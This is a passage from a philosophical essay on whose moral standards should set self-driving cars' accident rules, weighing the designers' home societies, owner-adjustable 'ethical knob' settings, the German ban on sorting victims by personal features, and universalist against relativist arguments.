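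The engineers might have arrived at the double weight by adjusting the car until test passengers in A felt comfortable. They might not have thought of it as a moral choice, but cyclists in C would bear the extra risk. Dignum cites work by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz which found that cultures hold quite similar moral values but prioritise them differently. People in A and C could both care about cyclists and passengers and still want different weights.

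All of this makes the home society's standards the likely default, but it doesn't make them right. They may not even be A's moral standards. Drivers in A may leave cyclists less room than they think they should, and a car that imitates them would also leave too little room by their own standards.

It would also be hard to measure how much of a car's behaviour abroad comes from its home society's moral priorities. Researchers could train one version of a system on data from A and another on data from C, then run both through the same simulated scenes. But if the version trained in A passed closer to cyclists, the cause might be a different attitude to cyclists' safety or just narrower roads in A. The Zagreb robotaxis don't provide clear evidence either, because local mapping could explain any change in how they drive there.

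### Firms, countries and permission

People in C never gave the firm in A authority over who dies on their roads. The engineers could reply that they are only following their own standards in their own work, but that work imposes risks on strangers. A better reply is that C's officials let the car in. If they knew its accident rule, they accepted A's standard for the time being and could change their minds, so the standard's authority in C comes from C. If they only checked the brakes and sensors, they didn't agree to anything about the boy.

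Leaving the choice to a firm in A also doesn't guarantee that the car will follow A's standards. The firm's managers may want a car that puts passengers first because such a car sells better, even if most people in A disapprove. Its engineers may come from a dozen countries. To find out what people in A believe, the firm would have to survey them, which would raise many of the same problems as surveying people in C.

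The problem gets worse when several firms design the car. Suppose a carmaker in A buys its driving software from a supplier in B, where most people would spare the younger person. The supplier sets the weights, but the carmaker's engineers can change them. Both teams then design the car's behaviour, so the car has two home societies that disagree about the boy.

Under integrative social contracts theory, the relevant community might be the engineers working on the car rather than either country. Puffer and McCarthy quote the theory's definition of a community as a self-defined group of people who interact in the context of shared tasks, values or goals and can establish ethical norms for themselves. Two engineering teams working on the same car could fit that definition. They might agree on a rule, such as always braking in lane because it is easiest to test, without asking anyone else in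 A or B what the car should do.

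## The case for the owner or passenger

Engineers who agree on such a rule won't be in the car when its brakes fail, but the owner may be. Drivers of ordinary cars decide for themselves whether to swerve, although a second or two may be too short for a real decision. An owner who lets software steer might reasonably expect it to make the choice she would have made, especially when her own life is at stake.

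### The car as moral proxy

A *moral proxy* answers a moral question on someone else's behalf, as a relative may do for an unconscious patient. Millar (2014), in *Technology as moral proxy*, argues that devices can be proxies too. Suppose a defibrillator implanted in a dying patient's chest keeps shocking her heart. It answers for her the question of whether to prolong her life, perhaps against her wishes. Millar calls it paternalism by design when a designer settles such questions without consulting the user, and he thinks engineers should sometimes avoid it by giving users more control.

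The Conversation's *Should your robot driver kill you to save a child's life?* makes the same argument about a car approaching a single-lane tunnel. A child has tripped and is blocking the entrance. The car can hit the child, or steer into the wall and kill the person inside. For that person this is an end-of-life decision, and medical ethics generally leaves such decisions to the individual they directly affect. A patient with cancer, for example, decides whether to have chemotherapy. The article adds that the tunnel problem has no correct answer, so a designer who chose the outcome for every driver would be choosing arbitrarily.

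The medical comparison works better for some choices than for others. An owner who wants the car to hit the wall risks only their own life, like a patient who refuses chemotherapy, but an owner who wants it to hit the child is deciding about someone else's life, which no patient gets to do. At the crossing in C, the comparison gives the owner hardly any claim, because both people who might die are outside the car. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma*, Millar argues only for designs that let drivers choose in many circumstances, with the tunnel as his main example.

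### The ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) describes a control that would give passengers this choice. In altruistic mode, the car always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, every life counts equally, so the car takes the course that kills fewer people. A default or a random choice breaks ties. An owner could turn the knob towards egoism when her child is on board and turn it back when she is alone.

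These modes are enough only if it is certain who will die. Since it usually isn't, the knob can also have continuous settings, which give the passenger and the person outside weights that add up to 1. Suppose the passenger's weight is 0.6 and a pedestrian's is 0.4. Swerving would kill the passenger with a probability of 0.5, and holding course would kill the pedestrian with a probability of 0.9. The car multiplies each probability by the weight of the person at risk and gets 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for holding course, so it swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 0.7, holding course would come to 0.28 and the car would not swerve, though a car with equal weights still would.

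Owners might disagree about how to compare risks as well as about weights. Suppose holding course would kill one pedestrian with a probability of 0.9, while swerving would expose three passers-by to a risk of 0.6 each. A car that adds up the risks would hold its course, because that gives 0.9 expected deaths rather than 1.8. The philosopher Derek Leben, drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice, would instead compare the worst-off person under each option. His car would swerve, because the highest risk anyone faced would then be 0.6 rather than 0.9. Contissa and colleagues find that result counterintuitive, but an owner who agreed with Leben couldn't make the car follow his rule by turning this knob.

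The knob also has no effect at the crossing in C. Contissa and his co-authors propose that when the passenger's life isn't at stake, the car should minimise deaths whatever the setting, and at the crossing one person dies either way. An owner from B who wants the car to spare the young would need a control that ranks strangers, which would give the owner much more power than the knob would.

### Who is liable for the setting

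The knob would change who is legally responsible for a death. Suppose a car can either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill the person inside. A human driver who stays on course to save her own life may have the defence of necessity, which can excuse harm done to avoid a serious and present danger. Contissa and colleagues argue that a programmer who made the car do the same couldn't use that defence, because he was in no danger and chose more deaths over fewer. If the passenger sets the knob to egoistic, the defence may apply again, since her life is at stake. She could still have to pay compensation, and her insurer would presumably charge her more. The manufacturer's legal position would be much the same as that of an ordinary carmaker, unless the knob allowed an illegal setting.

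The necessity defence probably doesn't extend this far. It commonly requires a present danger, and a passenger who chose her setting at home last month was in no danger then and had plenty of time to think. Contissa and his co-authors themselves treat timing as important in another case. A human driver may be excused for letting the car run into several people when she could have steered into one, because the law distinguishes killing from failing to prevent deaths. They say a passenger who chose in advance can't rely on that distinction, but they don't explain why choosing in advance should count against her there and not when she saves herself.

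Manufacturers have a reason to like the knob. In IEET's *Here’s a Terrible Idea*, the philosopher Patrick Lin considers the suggestion that a company can't be blamed for hard choices its customers made. The Conversation's *Self-driving cars need adjustable ethics set by owners* argues that a court could still fault the company for offering the choice. If the company escaped liability, the user would bear all of it, even if she had never thought seriously about life-and-death decisions.

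### A dial for everyday driving

Fatal dilemmas are rare, but a car distributes risk on every trip. Himmelreich (2020), in *Ethics of Technology needs more Political Philosophy*, gives the example of turning left across oncoming traffic. Each turn carries a negligible risk, but the injuries add up across a large fleet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one such turn in 50 million seriously injures someone. A passenger whose car makes 1,000 of these turns a year has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being in such a crash, and may sensibly accept that risk to get home sooner, but a fleet that makes 500 million a year would seriously injure about ten people.

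In his later article *No wheel but a dial* (2022), he argues that the existing arguments for letting passengers control how their car drives fail, as do those for mandatory settings. He uses what is reasonable in both sets of arguments to work out what any regulation of the cars' driving should achieve, and proposes a form of passenger control that would meet those requirements.

A passenger who could adjust the car's settings would have a good deal of influence over how it drives, even though she couldn't steer. *From perceived typicality of in-vehicle stylistic cues to autonomous vehicle acceptance* includes speed, following distance, lane changes, overtaking and responses to hazards in automated driving style. A nervous passenger could have the car go round the block to avoid a left turn. Human drivers already make choices like this. A passenger would see the effects every day and could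 change her mind, which she couldn't do with a setting that matters at most once in a lifetime.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma urges care even with modest choices like these, because the best policy for many cars may differ from the best choice for one. If a car is its user's proxy, it seems right to ask what that user would do in a single case, but a designer or regulator decides how a great many cars will behave. In Thoma's example, a rescue centre can save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. A cautious person could reasonably choose the certain rescue. Across a hundred such cases, however, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average instead of 100, and the probability of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. So a million owners could each give their car a defensible, cautious setting and together cause avoidable deaths, even if none of them is selfish.

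### The owner's conscience and the owner's country

The autonomy argument supports following the owner's personal morality, which may differ from her country's. Most people in B would spare the young, but suppose this owner thinks the choice should depend on the signal. If she has a control that covers such cases, her car will hold its course. A car that followed B's majority against her wishes would be as paternalistic as one that followed the engineers in A.

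As with the engineers in A, what the car should do when she drives in C depends largely on whether she regards accident rules as local conventions. If she does, the car should swerve there. Otherwise it should keep her setting. A control that offered only "spare the young" and "follow the signal" wouldn't let her express the first view, so it would need a third option for following the local standard.

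B's standards are harder to take abroad, because someone has to decide which owners they apply to. One owner may have left B as a child and lived in C for thirty years, and another may share the car with a husband from D. Software could easily check a passport or a number plate, but neither shows what an owner believes. A national standard might still be useful as a default for owners who never choose. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* (Formosa, 2022) defends a mixture of mandated defaults and limited user control, drawing on research into how the arrangement of options affects people's choices. If most owners never change the setting, whoever mandates the default decides how most cars behave.

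### What people say they want

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the best-known evidence on what owners would choose, reports six online surveys from 2015, each with 182 to 451 participants. All the participants lived in the United States and took the surveys for 25 cents on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

In one survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, only 23% approved of the sacrifice when it would save a single pedestrian. Participants in a third survey imagined riding with a family member. On a scale up to 100, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died. Another group divided 100 points between different algorithms. They gave the one that would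 kill a passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points when rating morality, 50 when rating cars for other people to have, and 33 when rating cars to buy themselves.

Participants also didn't want the government to impose a solution. Their median likelihood of buying an autonomous car was 59 without regulation and 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties. This is some support for the knob, since a mandatory impartial setting might keep people in more dangerous human-driven cars. But participants were stating intentions about a product they couldn't yet buy, based on scenarios in which it was certain who would die. The researchers warned that the gap reflected early opinion on a new public issue and might not last.

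The Open Roboethics initiative polled readers of the robotics site Robohub and asked more directly who should decide. Readers imagined themselves in the car in the tunnel problem. Robohub's *My autonomous car, my safety* reports that 64% would have the car go straight and kill the child, and that almost half found the choice easy. According to The Conversation's article on adjustable settings, 44% wanted the user to decide how the car behaves in an emergency, while about 33% chose lawmakers and 12% chose the car maker. Moon, Millar and colleagues, in *If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?*, found that nobody aged 45 or over chose lawmakers. Readers of a robotics site who choose to answer a poll aren't typical of the public, and even among them, fewer than half wanted the user to decide. They might also have answered differently if they had imagined themselves as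 the child's parents instead of in the car.

Newer surveys focus more on ordinary driving. Krügel and Uhl (2022) showed a representative German sample interactive pictures of traffic situations and asked which manoeuvres an autonomous car should choose. The answers differed significantly from a strategy of simply avoiding collisions, so people seem to have preferences about everyday risk that they could express with a dial. In *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026), 126 people, 115 of them living in Germany, rated how independently a car's software agent should carry out various actions. They mostly wanted it to make suggestions or ask for approval. The average level of autonomy they chose was 1.48 for overtaking and 2.77 for giving a weather update. Someone who wants to approve an overtaking manoeuvre may not want to choose who dies in a crash. In an emergency there is also no time to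 ask her, so any control she has must come from a setting she chose earlier.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that if owners choose their own settings, and choose as these surveys suggest, they may all end up less safe. They compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by choosing selfishly, whatever the others do, but when everyone does so, they are all worse off than if nobody had. Bracanović sets out their argument in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*.

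Suppose an owner's yearly risk of dying in traffic, in deaths per million owners, depends on her car's setting and everyone else's as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Everyone else is impartial | Everyone else is egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| She is impartial | 2 | 4 |
| She is egoistic | 1 | 3 |

Switching to egoistic lowers her risk from 2 to 1 if the others are impartial, and from 4 to 3 if they are egoistic. So every owner switches, and they all face a risk of 3 instead of 2. In a country with ten million owners, that is ten extra deaths a year. She can't fix this alone, because switching back would raise her own risk to 4. Gogoll and Müller think that even well-meaning owners would switch once they realised that others were taking advantage of them. They conclude that the state should make every car minimise the harm to everyone affected.

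The argument assumes that owners care mainly about their own safety. An owner who accepts a risk of 4 because she thinks egoism is wrong doesn't face the dilemma, although her choice puts her at greater risk. The argument also depends on how the risks are ranked. If a lone egoist's risk were 2.5, for instance, nobody would have a selfish reason to be the first to switch.

The dilemma is about passengers protecting themselves at other people's expense. An owner who tells her car to spare the boy instead of the adult is no safer for it, so this argument gives no reason to stop her. Favouritism is the more likely problem in her case. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* predicts that people who could program their cars to consider demographic features would save people like themselves, or their own families.

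A mandatory setting also has to apply to visitors. If C requires its residents' cars to be impartial but lets a driver from B keep an egoistic setting, she gets the lone egoist's risk of 1, while people in C bear the risk she avoids. C therefore has a reason to override the settings of foreign cars, and if it does, she can't use her own standard there.

### People outside the car

Bracanović argues that an egoistic setting uses pedestrians, who have no knob of their own, merely as a means to the passenger's survival, which Immanuel Kant's ethics forbids. A customer can assume that a delivery driver agrees to bring him a pizza, but not that the driver agrees to be run over so that the customer's car doesn't crash into a lorry. Bracanović thinks it equally unacceptable to decide who is worth saving by race, sex, ethnicity or age. This would rule out the setting the owner from B wants at the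 crossing.

He makes a similar objection to mandatory settings, because the state would also be sacrificing people who hadn't agreed to it, and would be taking a moral decision away from individuals. He would prefer cars with no rules for choosing one life over another, though even those cars would follow some rule in an accident. Missing consent is therefore a problem for C's rule as well as the owner's. But residents of C can at least campaign to change their own government's rule, and they have no such influence over a setting chosen by a stranger from B.

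The knob's defenders answer that the law could limit the settings. Contissa and colleagues consider a passenger who gives her own life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's life a weight of 0.05. Holding course is certain to kill the pedestrian, while swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger. The weighted loss is 0.05 for holding course and 0.095 for swerving, so the car holds course and kills the pedestrian. They doubt that this would be legal, and think each legal system should decide how much selfishness to allow.

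With a weight of 0.95 on the passenger's life, the car runs over a pedestrian it is certain to kill whenever swerving carries more than about a 5% risk of death for the passenger. If the law capped the weight at 0.6, the car would run over the pedestrian only when the passenger's risk was above two thirds. A cap of 0.5 would rule out the egoistic settings but still let the passenger choose to be impartial or to sacrifice herself.

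A cap protects pedestrians from the worst settings and weakens the prisoner's dilemma, but any cap above 0.5 would leave some of both problems. It also gives the place where the car drives some control over the owner's choice. If B allows settings up to 0.8 and C up to 0.6, an owner from B who has chosen 0.8 must lower it to 0.6 or less at the border.

### When the passenger owns nothing

In Zagreb, the robotaxi's owner is a company, Verne. A company has no conscience for the car to respect, so the autonomy argument has to be about the passenger instead. This works in principle because the ethical knob was always meant for passengers. A passenger could save her setting in the Uber app, and each car could load it when she got in.

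Letting passengers choose the settings would be awkward in practice. Two people sharing a ride may have different settings, and a car on its way to collect its next customer has no passenger whose settings it could use. A tourist riding to the airport could also become liable for a death caused by a car she first saw that morning, under an insurance policy that somebody else had arranged. An operator such as Verne might not want to explain that to her before the ride.

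Robotaxi passengers may have less control than people in ordinary taxis, who can at least ask the driver to slow down. According to the 2024 blog post *Can a passenger stop a self-driving car?*, which quotes an article on the rules of the American company Waymo, riders are not allowed to touch the vehicle controls, but they can contact the company through buttons in the car or the app.

If passengers don't choose a car's moral standards, the companies will. Contissa and colleagues expect market pressure to push manufacturers towards cars that put passengers first, because passengers decide which car to buy or rent. That pressure may be weaker for robotaxis, because someone who wants a ride across town is probably comparing prices and waiting times. She also has a reason to want robotaxis to protect pedestrians, since she becomes one when she gets out.

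Letting passengers choose the driving style would suit a hired car better than letting them choose how it acts in a fatal crash. *The future of mobility-as-a-service* notes that no default style will be the most comfortable for everyone, and cites studies in which a suitable style helped to build trust. Verne could offer gentler braking or a route with fewer left turns while still setting the rule for accidents itself. But if a "brisk" setting makes the car overtake cyclists more closely, the passenger is also choosing a risk for the cyclists.

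## The case for one standard everywhere

A car that overtakes a cyclist too closely puts her in the same danger whether a passenger, an engineer or a national majority chose the setting, and whichever country she is riding in. Moral universalists conclude that designers have the same obligations to her everywhere. She can be injured or killed, and she never agreed to the risk, whatever the people around her believe about cars.

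Universalists object that local standards make a pedestrian's claims depend on a poll. Suppose 52% of people in C think the car should spare the young, and a year later only 48% do. According to the simple relativism behind the relativistic car, swerving into the adult was right in the first year and wrong in the second, although nothing about the crossing has changed. A campaigner who said in the first year that the majority was wrong was, by definition, mistaken until she had won enough people over. Few campaigners see themselves that way, because they think their neighbours are already mistaken. Universalists would agree with the title of Lazar and Klein's (2018) response to the Moral Machine study, *Why we need more than just data to create ethical driverless cars*.

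A universal standard could be a complete rule for accidents or a short list of things no car may do. The best-known official attempt, from Germany, is closer to the list.

### The German ban on sorting victims

In 2016 the German transport ministry (then the BMVI) asked a commission led by Udo Di Fabio to write ethical guidelines for automated driving. Its 14 members included lawyers, philosophers, an auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the president of the national automobile club. The commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) contains 20 rules. Rule 9 forbids a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, and Germany wrote this ban into law in 2021. The rule also forbids offsetting victims against one another. According to Rule 8, a choice between one life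 and another depends so much on the situation that nobody can program it in a way that is beyond ethical question.

At the crossing, the ban rules out the standard of B and C, since sparing the boy because he is young distinguishes by age. But it doesn't clearly support A and D. Obeying a signal is conduct, not a personal feature, so the rules might allow a car to take it into account, but they don't require it. A car that brakes in its own lane whoever is in front of it would also comply, and it would kill the boy because he is in its path.

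The commission bases the ban on human dignity, which the German constitution protects. It cites a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court rejected a law that would have let the military shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The court held that sacrificing innocent passengers to save others would reduce the passengers to mere instruments. The commission admits that this position is controversial among lawyers and ethicists.

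The commission nevertheless thinks a car could be programmed to minimise the number of casualties, provided this lowers the risk equally for every road user. When engineers write such a rule, nobody knows who will be hit, so even the person it eventually kills had a reason to want it. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who they will be. In an invented example, minimising casualties cuts everyone's yearly risk of death from 5 in a million to 4. A rule that spares the young might cut a child's risk to 3 but raise an older person's to 6, so the older person would have had no reason to agree to it.

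This argument is weaker against rules based on age than against rules based on sex or race. Someone who lives under the second rule from birth is safer as a child and less safe in old age, and might consider that a good exchange. A rule that favours men never offers women anything in return. People who are already old when the cars arrive would bear the extra risk without having had the earlier protection, but that problem disappears after a few decades. Even a rule that minimises casualties might fail the condition of equal benefit, because it does more for people who walk in groups than for someone who usually walks alone.

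Di Fabio gave Lester another reason for the ban. He said Germans are sensitive about such choices because of "a dark past that has divided people up and sorted them out". A relativist could conclude that the ban is a German standard that doesn't apply in C, but the history may only explain why Germans noticed something that is true everywhere.

### The European expert group

The European Commission appointed its own group of 14 experts in 2019, chaired by Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the Moral Machine researchers. In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020) count the ban on using age and gender among the important principles set by earlier groups. They doubt that anyone can regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. They think its behaviour can still be ethical if it results from how the car distributes risk at all times, with the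 aim of safer roads and equality between categories of road users.

The group recommends that cars behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists where this is needed to give them the same level of protection as other road users. Suppose that passing at a distance of one metre is five times as dangerous for a cyclist as for someone in another car. A car that gave both of them one metre would protect the cyclist less, even though it treated them identically, so it should leave the cyclist more room.

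The group also names children and the elderly among the most vulnerable road users. A car that slows down for a child at the kerb is responding to age, which the German ban allows because no accident is yet unavoidable. In practice, though, such a precaution can help determine who dies if an accident later becomes unavoidable. If the car moves away from the child a few seconds before it reaches the crossing, it may be closer to an adult when its brakes fail.

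As an argument for universalism, the group's report is incomplete. It takes its principles from the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, and states explicitly that it does not discuss them philosophically. These sources give Croatia and Germany a common standard, whatever a Chinese software firm thinks, but they can't show what designers owe a pedestrian in Brazil. European bodies also differ in how far they go. France's National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (2022) discussed unavoidable accidents but made no specific recommendation.

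### A majority that wants to discriminate

Suppose most people in C believe that cars should always save white people before people of colour, or men before women. A car that follows the majority's moral beliefs would then have to do so. Pölzler calls this the most obvious objection to the relativistic car. If simple relativism is true, the car morally ought to behave this way in C, and members of the disfavoured group who complain are wrong by the standards of their own society.

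Pölzler treats this mainly as a theoretical objection to relativism and thinks it matters little in practice. He argues that a society that wanted racist cars would accept them, so they wouldn't slow the technology down. That is true, but it doesn't protect the people the cars would hit. He also expects few societies to want strongly racist or sexist rules, and notes that human rights law would sometimes prevent them. To support his expectation, he mentions that Moral Machine participants in every group of countries tended to spare women over men. This suggests little demand for cars that favour men, but it is itself a preference based on sex, and the German ban would stop a car from acting on it.

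The objection has some support from real societies. Lester reports that players in countries with high economic inequality were more likely to spare a business executive than a homeless person. The players were volunteers, so they can't represent whole populations. When Lester asked Azim Shariff about the prejudice in the data, he laughed and said it suggested that "we shouldn't leave decisions completely in the hands of the demos".

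### Wong's universal limits

Pölzler partly concedes the theoretical objection. He adopts the philosopher David Wong's view that a society's beliefs determine what is right only within universal limits set by human nature and the conditions of human life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wong thinks morality serves to promote both social cooperation and individual flourishing. Since people are fairly self-interested but still have to cooperate, any adequate morality will include some form of reciprocity, or returning good for good. Many moralities can meet these requirements, and they often share values but rank them differently.

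Pölzler suggests that such limits could let cars kill the adult in one society and the boy in another, while forbidding them anywhere from always favouring men or white people. The limits would then serve much the same purpose for a relativist as hypernorms do in business ethics.

Wong's limits may not exclude the racist car. Suppose human drivers kill 10 people in a million each year, whatever their race. A car that treats everyone equally would cut this to 4, and a racist car would cut it to 2 for the favoured race and 6 for the other. Members of the disfavoured race are still safer than they were with human drivers. They get something in return for sharing the road, and might go on cooperating. To call the exchange unfair, the relativist has to compare their 6 with the 4 they would have had as equals, and so has to assume that they are entitled to equal treatment, which is roughly what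 the universalist claimed at the start. Wong could answer that nobody flourishes in a society that openly values their life less than their neighbour's. This seems right, but the answer depends heavily on what counts as flourishing.

How much room this leaves for relativism depends on how much the limits cover. The philosopher David Copp, who also combines relativism with fixed human needs, expects the justified moral codes of different societies to be quite similar, because every society has the same basic needs. If he is right, there may be little for local opinion to settle. Wong leaves more room. The choice between the boy and the adult plausibly falls within it, since people everywhere could value both children's lives and obedience to signals but rank them differently. The German commission would disagree, because its ban covers age as well as gender. So a relativist who accepts universal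 limits and a universalist who accepts the German ban can agree about the racist car but disagree about this crossing.

Some universalists would also allow local choice here. They could say that both rules are objectively permissible, and their car might then behave exactly like Pölzler's. But they would disagree with the relativist if C's parliament chose the signal rule although most people in C prefer to spare the young. The relativist would think parliament chose the wrong rule, while these universalists would consider either rule acceptable.

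### Di Fabio's hypothetical

Di Fabio worries that China might want cars to spare people with high social-credit scores, which rate civic behaviour. Lester presents this hypothetical case as a concern about letting autocratic governments change the code, and doesn't report that any government has asked for such a car.

Simple relativism has a partial answer, because the relativistic car follows what most people believe, not what their government wants. If most Chinese people thought the scores should not affect a car's decisions in a crash, using them would be wrong by Chinese standards. But if most people approved of using them, only a universal limit could rule it out.

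A limit that does this is hard to write, because a score for civic behaviour and a judgement about who obeyed the signal both record conduct. Someone who rejects the score but accepts the judgement needs a reason to treat them differently. One possible reason is that crossing against the signal helped to create the danger, while an unpaid fine from last year did not. The German ban covers "any distinction based on personal features", which might include a score, but its examples are all things people don't choose, such as age and gender. A manufacturer that wanted to refuse such an order on principle would do better to say that only conduct that contributed to the danger can count.

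### Left in England, right in France

A single moral standard can require different behaviour in different places. In Harman's example, drivers should keep left in England and right in France because the same demand applies to both, to follow local law and custom. He counts a difference between people as relativist only if no such shared demand explains it by their different situations.

Accident rules can vary in the same way when the facts vary. Suppose the universal principle is that a car shouldn't shift danger onto someone who relied on the traffic rules. In country A the signals work, and a person who crosses on red has usually chosen to take a risk. In another country half the signals are broken, so crossing on red is little evidence that a person chose to take a risk. A car following the principle could give weight to the signal in A and ignore it in the other country, without relying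 on either country's moral opinions.

It is much more doubtful that sparing the young can be a local convention like driving on the left. Nobody has much reason to care which side of the road a country uses, as long as everyone uses the same one. Sweden's switch from left to right in 1967 was a nuisance, but it didn't make one group permanently safer at the expense of another. If C switched from sparing the young to following the signal, danger would move from adults to children, and parents would have a reason to object even if every car switched on the same night.

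Coordination still matters somewhat in accident rules. Pedestrians who know what cars will do can plan for it, and cars that react in the same way may cause fewer deaths in a pile-up. These benefits are a reason to have a shared rule, but many different rules would provide them, including a racist one. A person of the disfavoured race might know what to expect from the cars and still be just as wronged when one hits him.

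Rules about who gives way burden one driver at each junction, but over a year most drivers wait about as often as others wait for them, so a country can reasonably pick whichever rule it likes. A rule that spares the young offers a similar exchange over a lifetime to people who grow up with it, but a rule based on race never does. This suggests that local custom can settle more than which side to drive on, so long as the burdens even out for each person. They don't even out for the adult visitor from D, who takes on the extra risk in C without having benefited from the rule as a child there.

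### Tolerating a rule one thinks wrong

Universalists who think C's rule is wrong may still not want to interfere with it. Pölzler's tolerant universalist wouldn't try to convert the people of C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes tolerance in this sense as a policy of not interfering with people who act on moral judgements we reject, when reason can't resolve the disagreement.

Universalists can defend such a policy more directly than relativists can. They can say that every society has a duty to let others govern their own roads, whether or not it believes it does. A simple relativist can say only that tolerance is right for societies that value it. Wong once proposed a way round this, based on the principle that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify the interference to them if they were rational and well informed. If C's values differ from A's at the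 deepest level, engineers in A may have no argument that people in C would have reason to accept, and in that case should leave C's rule alone. But the principle itself has to be acceptable to people in A.

A foreign government can easily tolerate C's rule by doing nothing, but a carmaker in A that wants to sell in C has to install some rule. It interferes if it installs its own, while installing C's means its engineers help to bring about deaths they think are wrong. It can avoid both only by staying out of the market. Wong's later work recommends what he calls accommodation, which includes learning from people we disagree with, compromising and preserving the relationship. For the carmaker, this might mean offering C a car that brakes in its lane and ignores age and the signal, if people in C could accept that as a second-best option.

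Tolerance between societies can also harm the people inside them. A universalist who lets C's majority keep its rule accepts that cars following it will kill adults who, in her view, had a right to be spared. Some of those adults will have voted against the rule, and the visitor from D had no vote. The universalist may think tolerance is still justified when the rule is a reasonable mistake about age. She can hardly think so about the racist car, so even a very tolerant universalist must set some limits.

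### Someone has to choose the theory

Relativists can reply that calling for one standard everywhere doesn't settle which standard to use. Universalists disagree among themselves, so somebody has to decide whose theory goes into the car. Suppose the car's brakes have failed and it is heading for five people, but it could swerve and hit one person instead. A utilitarian would make it swerve, but many deontologists would not. If a panel in Berlin or Brussels picks one of these theories for the whole world, people in C may see little difference between this supposedly universal truth and A's opinion.

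The German commission illustrates the difficulty. It forbids offsetting one person's life against another's, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Engineers write all of a car's programming in advance, so it isn't clear which principle applies to a choice between five people and one. The commission thought a different decision might be needed when several lives are already in immediate danger, but its 14 members, working under one constitution, failed to reach full agreement and recommended further study.

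Disagreement doesn't prove that there is no right answer, and relativists have similar problems. Someone has to decide, as Pölzler acknowledges, whether a bare majority is enough and whether to count people's first reactions or only their considered beliefs, and those decisions can also change who dies.

Universalists disagree much less about some rules than about others. A Kantian would reject a car that ranks people by race because it denies their equal dignity, and a utilitarian would normally reject it because of the fear and resentment it would cause. A manufacturer that can't tell which theory is right can therefore still be fairly confident in ruling that car out. It can't be nearly as confident about the boy and the adult, because even utilitarians could disagree about whether the years the boy has left matter more than keeping pedestrians in the habit of obeying signals. In that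 case, the manufacturer might let C's preference break the tie without being a relativist.

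## Does being most affected make a population the right judge?

Letting C's preference break a tie gives C a fairly small role. Pölzler's argument for the relativistic car gives it a much bigger one, and the argument is easier to assess with numbered premises:

1. An accident rule is right or wrong only relative to the moral beliefs of appraisers, the people who judge it.
2. The appraisers who count are the people the rule affects most.
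3. A car's accident rule affects the people of the operating society most.
4. So the moral beliefs of the operating society determine which accident rule is right there.

Appraiser relativism supplies only premise 1. An engineer in A who judges that the car should hold its course in C is also an appraiser, and the theory gives no reason to rank her judgment below that of a pedestrian in C. A relativist could accept premise 1 and still let the engineers, the owners, or everyone who has an opinion decide.

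The same gap appears outside Pölzler's work. Stojanovic points out in *Relativism* that general relativist theories leave open whose norms matter, so a specific ethical theory has to specify them. She compares relativism about morality with relativism about motion. The Eiffel Tower is still relative to the Palais de Chaillot and moving relative to the Sun. The fact that all motion is relative doesn't settle which of the two to measure against, because that depends on what someone wants to know. A car designer similarly needs a reason to judge the rule by C's beliefs.

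### When appraisers conflict

In a 1976 paper, the philosopher David Lyons discussed what happens when appraisers disagree. MIT OpenCourseWare's *My Notes on Lyons, “Ethical Relativism and the Problem of Incoherence”* (2009) illustrates his argument with an abortion case. Alice judges that Claudia's abortion was wrong, but Barbara, who belongs to a group with different norms, disagrees. Under appraiser relativism both judgements are valid, yet they seem to contradict each other. Agent relativism mostly avoids this problem because only the norms of Claudia's group count, but the problem returns if she belongs to two groups that disagree.

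The resident of C and the engineer in A have the same problem when they disagree about the crossing.

Lyons considers several replies open to the relativist. One is to say only that each speaker is *justified*, given the principles she accepts. This is coherent, since two people with different evidence can both be justified when one predicts rain and the other a dry day. But only one of those predictions will be correct, and a universalist can agree that the resident and the engineer are both justified while holding that at most one of them is correct.

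Or the relativist might reinterpret what they say. The resident means that swerving fits her group's norms, and the engineer means that it violates his group's norms, so both statements can be true. Lyons objects that the two are then talking past each other, although they think they are arguing about the same car. People from different groups can't properly agree either. If the visitor from D and the engineer from A both said that the car should hold its course, one would be making a claim about D's norms and the other about A's. The reinterpretation also doesn't help the designer decide what rule to write, because she already knew that swerving fits C's norms and violates A's.

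A relativist can answer that the real disagreement is between attitudes, because one person is for swerving and the other is against it. Lyons doubts this, arguing that moral attitudes rest on moral beliefs and that it is unclear how a belief about C's norms and a belief about A's norms could support conflicting attitudes. I don't think this objection is decisive, and the MIT notes themselves question it using matters of taste.

 

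Even if the answer works, two conflicting attitudes to one car leave the designer where she was.

Pölzler avoids the conflict by counting only one population for each road. When the engineer in A says that the car should hold its course in C, the statement fits A's norms, so under premise 1 it should be true relative to A. But if only C's beliefs count, it is simply false. The result is an odd kind of relativism about places, in which everyone who talks about C's roads has to use C's standards.

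Pölzler could keep appraiser relativism by treating premise 2 as practical advice. The engineer and the resident would each be right by their own standards, and the car would follow the resident's because the rule affects her more. But he would need an argument that the standards of the people a rule affects most should prevail, and relativism doesn't provide one.

### From having a say to having the only say

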